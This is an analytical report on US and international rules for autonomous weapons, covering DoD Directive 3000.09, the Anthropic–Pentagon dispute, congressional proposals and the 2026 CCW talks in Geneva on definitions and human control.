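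Ray Ramos, who led soldiers in a US Army Ranger platoon, begins *We Shot the Wrong People* (Modern War Institute at West Point, 2026) with his own mistake during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. After about 20 hours, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

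Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, but thinks AI cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat. On a ruined street, a crouching child might be playing, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from the child's behaviour and the context.

Ramos's story gives Arkin's side some support, and it does not show that people judge better than machines. But Ramos doesn't blame fear or anger. His reports all agreed, and a machine without those emotions might also have fired if given the same reports. He thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. This is a good argument for showing operators contrary evidence, and for Arkin's governor if it can stop an attack but not start one. One incident is not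 enough evidence for Ramos's claim that AI can never replace soldiers' judgement in close combat.

### Questions for an inspector

An operator who knows only what the machine tells her can add almost nothing to its decision, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) argues. An inspector can therefore start with what the operator knows, and put these questions to her as well as to her commander:

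1. What did you know about the last target that the software had not told you?
2. How long does a proper check take, and how long do you get in the busiest hour?
3. What does the weapon do if you do nothing, or if it loses its link?
4. Is it harder to reject a target than to approve it?
5. When did you last reject one, and how did your superiors react?
6. How many planted errors have you caught, and how many right targets have you refused?
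7. Who can widen the limits or lift the cap on decisions, and when did someone last do so?
8. Has anyone changed the software since your crew's last test?
9. What would you have asked about the last target if you had had ten more seconds?

The Cove suggests that legal officers ask commanders a version of the last question before a strike. If the operator answers that she would have asked whether anyone lived in the building, she approved the strike too soon.

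## How the United States sorts weapons by autonomy

The United States examines some weapons before developing or fielding them. It chooses them largely by how autonomous they are. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out the procedure. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

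The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select their own targets. It leaves out mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons, which probably excludes software such as Maven that recommends targets for weapons to strike.

### Three categories

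The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" by itself after activation. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype that lets the operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The United States defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do. If the Army bought a drone whose software could choose targets and switched that function off, the drone would be semi-autonomous because of how the Army intended to use it. A strict reader could still call it autonomous because the software is capable of choosing targets.

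The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes to get the same approval as an autonomous one, unless its use is exempt. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons again depends on intention, since it covers only weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A function that the manufacturer built but the Army does not plan to use might not count as such a mode. The directive does forbid commanders to use or modify a weapon beyond its approval.

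### No ban, and no human in the loop

Senior officials can approve a weapon that selects and engages targets with nobody watching, provided that it meets the directive's conditions. Contrary to what many people believe, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

In June 2026 a defence official said that the directive keeps a human in the loop. The directive requires this for semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, but not for autonomous ones. The official may have been describing current practice, or may have counted the commander who activates the weapon as the human in the loop, though by that standard a landmine would also have one because a soldier laid it.

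Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. There may well be none in service, but the directive can't show that, because it requires approval before the military fields such a weapon but doesn't require the Pentagon to announce that approval.

The directive requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but it does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. It is sensible not to demand the same control over a ship's gun and a drone above a town. But because the directive sets no minimum, its standard is hard to fail. A reviewer could decide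 that a commander exercises enough judgement by choosing an area and launching a munition to search it for six hours, and no definition in the directive would contradict that decision.

Some other requirements are more concrete and also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. The operator's screen must make clear what she has to do and what the system will do. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement.

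Still, an operator may stop exercising judgement even when the system allows it, as when a drone operator approves targets at a glance. The directive doesn't require reviewers to measure how often operators accept wrong recommendations.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, which begins once engineers have a preliminary design. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. "Fielding" means operational use, so a test or an exercise does not require the second approval.

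At the first review, the officials check whether the weapon's design and the plans for it allow appropriate human judgement, keep attacks within the intended time and area, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for completed work, including tests under realistic conditions, a full legal review, a way to monitor changes in how and where forces use the weapon, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

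Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal checks:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that leave little time or involve many weapons at once. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
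- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The exemption for weapons that defend bases covers guns such as C-RAM. It also seems to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements in 2003, so an exemption for defensive weapons can include weapons with a bad record.

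The exemption for defending drones and uncrewed vessels is more recent. The US Department of Defense's 2012 version exempted only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The best argument for automatic defence is that it saves the crew under attack, which doesn't apply to uncrewed craft. An operator must still supervise the defence, but may be far away and dependent on a radio link.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 clause does not include that exception, but another paragraph still requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

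### A loitering munition goes through the procedure

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that destroys rocket launchers. In the first version, software searches the munition's video for launchers and marks them on a screen. An operator chooses one, and the munition follows it and dives at it, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

The munition is semi-autonomous because the operator decides which launcher to attack. Officials document its exemption before development and again before fielding, and the Army buys it in the usual way. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether the classification is right, but only when the service or agency asks.

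A year later, engineers write an update that lets the munition search an area and attack any launcher it recognises. The airframe and warhead stay the same, but the modified munition counts as a new autonomous weapon. The Army must get approval before formal development of the update and again before fielding it. Adding an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need review because it is used to attack launchers, not for defence.

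After the munition passes review, the Army wants to add supply lorries to its target list. A change of target needs a new review if it differs "substantially" from what the officials approved. There would be a strong case for reviewing the addition of lorries, since civilians drive them too, but the directive sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to decide whether the change is large enough to report.

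| Version of the munition | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks one launcher | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator picks six launchers parked together, and software assigns a munition to each | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It attacks any launcher of a given model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| It does the same, but an operator can abort | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| It picks its own target only if it loses its link | Autonomous in that mode | Yes |
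| It intercepts drones attacking a base, and an operator can abort | Operator-supervised | No |
| It searches for radars and only jams them | Autonomous | No |

The directive handles software updates well because the munition's classification changes when its function does. It works much less well when the operator's behaviour changes. If the first version's crew starts approving every marked box, nothing in the directive requires the three officials to review the munition.

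### Where a target group ends

The six parked launchers in the table are a "specific target group". An operator can select the whole group and leave the weapon to select among its members. The 2012 directive used the term without defining it, but the 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships.

The directive's glossary rules out a general class of targets, and even a specific type such as a particular model of tank. This is clearer than Just Security implies when it objects that the Pentagon has not explained how narrowly a target group must be defined, and suggests that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad.

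In a harder example from Just Security, a surveillance aircraft detects a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. The drones arrive 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the swarm is allowed to search for them one by one.

At 15 kilometres an hour, a tank can cover 5 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. If the commander selected a formation of ten tanks and another unit has five of the same model nearby, the drones cannot distinguish the selected ten unless something kept track of them. Without tracking, they will attack any tanks of that model they find. The swarm is then attacking a type of tank instead of the chosen formation, and a type of tank is not a group under the glossary.

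One workable test is whether the weapon can tell a member of the group from an identical object outside it. The weapon can do this if it has followed each tank since the commander chose the formation, or if the tanks are still parked together with no others in the area. If it can't, the weapon is selecting the target, and the Army should have sent it for review.

Homing missiles also make the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons less clear. The directive counts some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics to "maximize the probability" that the missile's sensor will detect only the selected targets. It doesn't specify how high that probability must be. A missile fired at a lone ship and one fired into a crowded strait could both qualify, although the second is much more likely to find a ship that nobody chose.

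### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 these distinctions became part of a public dispute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised concerns about unchecked government use of AI, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 26 February 2026). The Pentagon responded with an ultimatum, and then with measures in February and March that Liang calls unprecedented and coercive.

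The directive allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than the government's own policy. If the directive had banned them, the part of the dispute about weapons would have mattered much less. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it may sound, because the directive is not a law. A use could be lawful even if the directive required a review first, and the Pentagon could change that requirement.

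The Pentagon's position also has merit. Elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and a supplier that can withdraw a tool in wartime endangers the soldiers who depend on it. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The directive does little to address this kind of disagreement because it sorts whole weapon systems, while a language model may contribute to many of them or to none. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the directive would categorize AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The directive's glossary provides one answer by defining an operator as a person. A missile whose targets come from an AI agent, with no person selecting them, therefore can't count as semi-autonomous.

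### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon could meet the definition if its crew could correct it after a bad strike, although the updated directive could demand more.

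Several passages in the memorandum also bear on the dispute with Anthropic, though it does not name the company. Agencies must make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

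No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late or may have issued guidance without publishing it. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new policy may stay secret. Until a new text appears, outsiders can check a weapon only against the 2023 version.

### What Congress proposed

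The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put much of the directive into law. Liang describes the rules that it added in June to its draft of the annual defence bill:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon.
- The weapon must have a way to intervene or end its use of force, and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
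- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also have written the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by changing its own policy. It would have banned the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee did not oppose autonomous weapons. Its text largely followed a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced in June 2026 with the stated aim of "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems".

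The committee also took substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require supervision and a means of stopping the weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could therefore design a munition with no radio and then argue that supervision was not appropriate to its design.

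The bill's provisions on records and incidents are stronger. A weapon would have to record both how it chose its target and what the operator did, in enough detail for a later review. The register would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired. Such a register could have captured the near misses that the Army failed to act on before Patriot's accidents in 2003. Operators could report problems without fear of reprisal, as pilots do under the aviation systems that Kelly used as a model for the register. The bill would also require new tests after any significant software update.

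The U.S. Senate bill would have the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation certify unsupervised weapons, and the committee's draft also relied on that office for testing. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Even a strict rule would be weak if few people had time to run the tests.

The House committee's version was less specific. It told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

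On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. It is not yet clear what became of the Senate's rules. The section headings on procurement and research in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels, but no general rules on supervising autonomous weapons. The bill has nine divisions, so such rules could appear elsewhere in it.

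### Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress was working on the bill, the Pentagon began building an organisation to use more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

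Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes its draft bill as "permitting" a similar command, whereas Liang describes it as requiring one. According to the Pentagon memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

The command's name is a poor guide to how autonomous its weapons will be. Many of the drones it buys may be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, and creating the command does not change the directive's categories. The command could still change how well the review works, because its mission statement stresses speed, low cost and large numbers. Three officials can examine a handful of weapons closely, but they would struggle to do so for dozens of cheap drones whose software changes every month.

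### Tighter definitions, faster approval or a ban

Just Security argues that the Pentagon should keep its categories but make them more precise. The new directive should explain how they apply to current weapons, where a target group ends and how to treat AI that works across many connected systems. These changes would help honest officials most, because they would know when to ask for a review. They would do less to stop a commander from avoiding review, unless someone outside the service also checked the classification.

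The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals moved ahead with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Similar impatience with bureaucracy led the Pentagon to change how it buys counter-drone weapons. In October a spokesperson said that the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo aimed to shorten the approval process (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

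Delays in defending bases against drones can lead to deaths, but the senior review is probably not the cause of those delays, because supervised weapons that defend bases are already exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review for others. The case for speed is stronger for weapons that attack, which need review and whose software may be out of date before three officials have approved it. The White House memorandum gives no figure for how long reviews take and names no weapon they have delayed. Officials could speed up the procedure by approving a range of software changes in advance, such as better tracking of the same targets, and keeping the full review for new targets or areas.

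Human Rights Watch wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons and does not accept review by officials as a substitute. In its 2013 assessment, it welcomed the original directive as effectively a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, a description that probably encouraged the belief that the United States had forbidden them. But it objected that senior officials could waive the restriction, that the key terms were ambiguous, and that the policy did not bind other agencies such as the CIA.

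The 2023 version addresses only part of that criticism. It defines target groups but not "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the officials who decide whether a weapon meets that standard work for the department that wants to use it. Their review can still stop a badly designed weapon, but it offers much less protection if the department's leaders have already decided they want the weapon quickly.

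## Definitions and human control in the Geneva treaty talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit defence ministries in a way that the American directive cannot, because no government could rewrite a treaty alone. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on such weapons as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 an expert group open to all the parties has done most of the work. The states had to agree on what an autonomous weapon is before they could agree on what to restrict, and some governments proposed definitions that fitted almost no existing weapons.

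### Three definitions

In its 2021 position, the ICRC defined autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Such a weapon starts a strike by itself when its sensors match something to a target profile, so the user may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

The British Ministry of Defence defined autonomy far more strictly in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". A machine that could not understand a situation as well as a person counted as automated, however complex the rules it followed. To meet the definition, a drone ordered to stop the enemy resupplying a town would have to work out whether to attack the lorries, the depot or the bridge, and understand how each choice would affect the battle.

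No weapon could do that in 2011, so the British government could say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, without giving up a programme. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments and asked for a new one.

In a working paper the same year, China defined autonomous weapons by five features. The weapon is lethal. No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. It also learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expect. China presented these features as the minimum, so a weapon that lacks even one falls outside the definition.

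| Does the definition cover it? | ICRC | United Kingdom, 2011 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence mine, armed | Yes | No, it follows fixed rules | No, it does not learn |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes | No, it follows fixed rules | No, the crew can stop it |
| Harpy, launched | Yes | No, it follows fixed rules | No, it attacks only listed radars |
| Molniya, locked on by an operator | No, a person chose the target | No | No, a person chose the target |
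| V2U, as Ukrainian specialists describe it | Yes | No sign that it understands intent | No sign that it learns in flight |

The easiest way to take a weapon outside the Chinese definition is to add an abort button. A drone that finds and attacks people by itself would no longer count if it had one, even if the operator could not see what it was about to hit. The fourth feature narrows the definition further, because it limits the definition to weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which international humanitarian law already forbids. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition it would have given up almost nothing.

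### From meaningful human control to the 42 states

Campaigners tried to avoid the argument about machines by specifying what people must do. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, called in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It argued that a machine should not use force without any human control. It included the word "meaningful" because it did not consider a person to be in control if she presses a button whenever a computer prompts her to, without understanding the situation.

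Article 36 named three minimum requirements for human control. The people responsible for an attack need enough information about the target area and about why something has become a target. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Many states adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control over a weapon's critical functions. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because it thought the aim was for a machine to carry out its commander's intention, and that close manual control could sometimes make this less likely.

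The expert group looked for wording that both sides could accept. A July 2024 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 treated this as another name for meaningful human control and insisted that states must not permit any weapon without it. By November the draft used "control" instead of "involvement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

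Brazil read out a statement in September 2025 in which 42 states called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin. The Nordic countries were among them (Creutz, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026). Brazil had asked for meaningful human control seven years earlier but was now prepared to negotiate from a text that used another phrase. By 4 September 2026 the number of states willing to negotiate from the draft had risen to 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, making up about 55% of its 128 parties.

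### What each phrase asks of a commander

The three phrases would impose different requirements on a commander who wants to launch a munition that will hunt rocket launchers for six hours anywhere within 20 kilometres of a set point.

| Standard | What she would have to do | Could she launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as Article 36 described it in 2013 | Know the area and why the munition would attack an object, start the attack deliberately, and answer for it | Probably not for six hours, because she can't know who will be there at the end |
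| Appropriate levels of human judgment, in US policy | Apply the judgement her department considers right for this weapon and use | Yes, if reviewers accept her choice of target type, area and time |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control, in the 2025 draft | Make sure that a person assesses the law and that she can anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting targets, area, time and number of strikes | Yes over empty country, but near a town she might have to cut the search to minutes |

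Even meaningful human control does not necessarily require a person to approve every strike. Article 36 applied the term to "individual attacks", and military lawyers can count several strikes as one attack. When an attack is defined more broadly, the commander has to know less about each target.

"Context-appropriate" also doesn't specify when people must exercise control. In 2025 the expert group's chair asked delegations whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, a commander meets the requirement by setting the system's limits. Otherwise, someone has to watch the munition and be able to stop it, which jamming may make impossible.

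In September 2026, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control for itself, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A requirement for human control would then oblige commanders to do only what their own governments had already decided.

### What counts as a weapon in the agreed text

The expert group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. This version is a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument.

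Paragraph 25 of the adopted report "characterizes" a lethal autonomous weapon system, a more cautious word than "defines" that the states chose. The paragraph, quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify a target, select it and engage it with fatal results, while no human operator intervenes.

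Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group had understood this paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. The group based its understanding on what a system is capable of doing, and had rejected proposals based on the system's purpose or primary function. A drone might therefore still count as autonomous even if the army had switched off its target-choosing function, although the American directive could class it as semi-autonomous.

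States also disagreed about the word "lethal". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, did not mention death in its main definition and included weapons used only to damage objects or injure people. A later draft inserted "with lethal force", which Israel's delegate welcomed, according to another UN transcript. The final wording refers to loss of life, but the chair explained that a weapon need only be "capable" of causing it. A munition that can kill a radar's crew would therefore count even if it dived at an unattended radar. Phalanx would probably count too, since it can hit an aircraft with people inside.

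Another passage deals with weapons that select among targets a person has already picked. The chair reads a "specific group of targets" as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, a weapon is autonomous if they give it only a category, such as a model of tank, and it selects which objects to attack. This closely resembles the American rule on target groups and has the same problem once the formation scatters.

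Adding a verb to the definition can also narrow it. In September 2025 delegates discussed whether to add "identify" to the older phrase "select and engage". A weapon now has to be able to do all three, so a government could argue that a pressure mine falls outside the definition because it identifies nothing. Article 36 had pointed out in 2024 that mines fitted the definition, although the draft at the time excluded them by name. The December 2025 draft left room for states to exclude certain types of weapon later.

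Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said the new phrase means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. The combination that counts as the weapon could change from hour to hour. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon but could feed information to one.

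A weapon that attacks unless its operator stops it also fits the definition, because it can complete the attack without her. A weapon that cannot fire until she approves falls outside the definition, however little she checks. It may still fit if approval is only a software setting that the force could turn off, because the system could then attack without it. Under the December draft, states were to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but only in lethal autonomous weapons. That rule would not cover a drone operator who approves targets at a glance, nor would it protect people whose names Lavender put on a list.

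### Prohibitions, limits and human judgement

The December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons in these cases:

- The weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason.
- Its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires in the circumstances.
- The attack is directed at civilians or civilian objects.

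Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft's prohibitions largely repeat existing law. It asked for two more prohibitions, one on weapons that target people and one on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The November 2024 version of the rolling text had come closer to the second request, since it prohibited weapons that operated without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later the draft said that such judgement and control were "needed", which is easier to satisfy than a ban.

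The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) was more positive about the rule on effects, because that rule turns the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into something a commander can apply. A commander who can't say what a munition might hit in its fifth hour may not let it operate that long. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people. It could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces would use these weapons and that criminals would get hold of them.

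The draft's limits on use resemble the conditions in the seven-step record. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters on its own, including through machine learning during use.

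The December draft would also have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but this limit was gone by July 2026. The ICRC asked the group to restore it in a clearer form, restricting the weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

Under another passage, states were not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not comply with the law. The chair removed it on 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

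The wording on the human role had also changed by September, when both the chair and Türkiye's delegate described it as "control and human judgment". With the words in that order, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human. Türkiye stated for the record that the text set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that "must" in the report referred only to obligations each state already had.

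Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and the result fell well below its expectations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

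Many states want a treaty to follow a "two-tier approach", which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others. They believe limits on area and time can make some of these weapons acceptable, while others are too dangerous under any limits. Switzerland told the expert group that it would judge the final text partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

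Under the ICRC's proposals, a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters an area would be illegal, even if it had an excellent record and a well-trained owner. An army could keep a Harpy, because the radars it attacks are military by nature, but would have to limit where and how long it searched. A munition that attacked lorries would break the restriction on targets, because a lorry is military only while an army uses it.

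Under the December draft, the army could use all three if it could anticipate and limit their effects and otherwise obey the law. The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects also depends on the circumstances, since a munition might be lawful in a desert and unlawful near a city. This makes the ban more a strict condition on use than a ban on a type of weapon. Almost no weapon would fall into the banned tier unless it was already illegal.

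Russia and the United States argue that existing law suffices, as ThePrint reported from Reuters in March 2026. Russia's delegate added in September that he had heard no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons might reduce harm. The two governments have a point that a commander who bombs a bus commits the same violation whether software or a person chose the target. But they do not explain how a court would decide what control the law already requires when governments disagree about it. Austria warned that without a common rule, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

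### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, ABC News reported. The parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision.

Russia stalled the talks on the first morning by refusing to adopt the agenda, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The talks continued informally. Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that the United States then proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines.

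JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

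Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal then shrank. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text.
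- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law and add rules "where appropriate".
- Overnight, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol. Then the presumption disappeared.
- At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".
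- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia had reportedly objected to all of those words, and delegates said informally that its negotiators had no instructions to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states wanting a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, and government experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more negative view of it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

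The verb in the Geneva mandate leaves a treaty possible. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. However, the Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument", which could turn out to be a list of recommendations. Russia, the United States or any other party can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

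Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated one separately and signed it in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could give the majority its ban on those that target people, and might put some pressure on governments that stayed out, but it would not bind Russia, whose drones hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

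## Comparing graded and binary definitions

Government experts have until 2028 to elaborate the instrument that states agreed on in Geneva. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. Those states may still disagree about what the instrument should cover. A drafter has four basic options:

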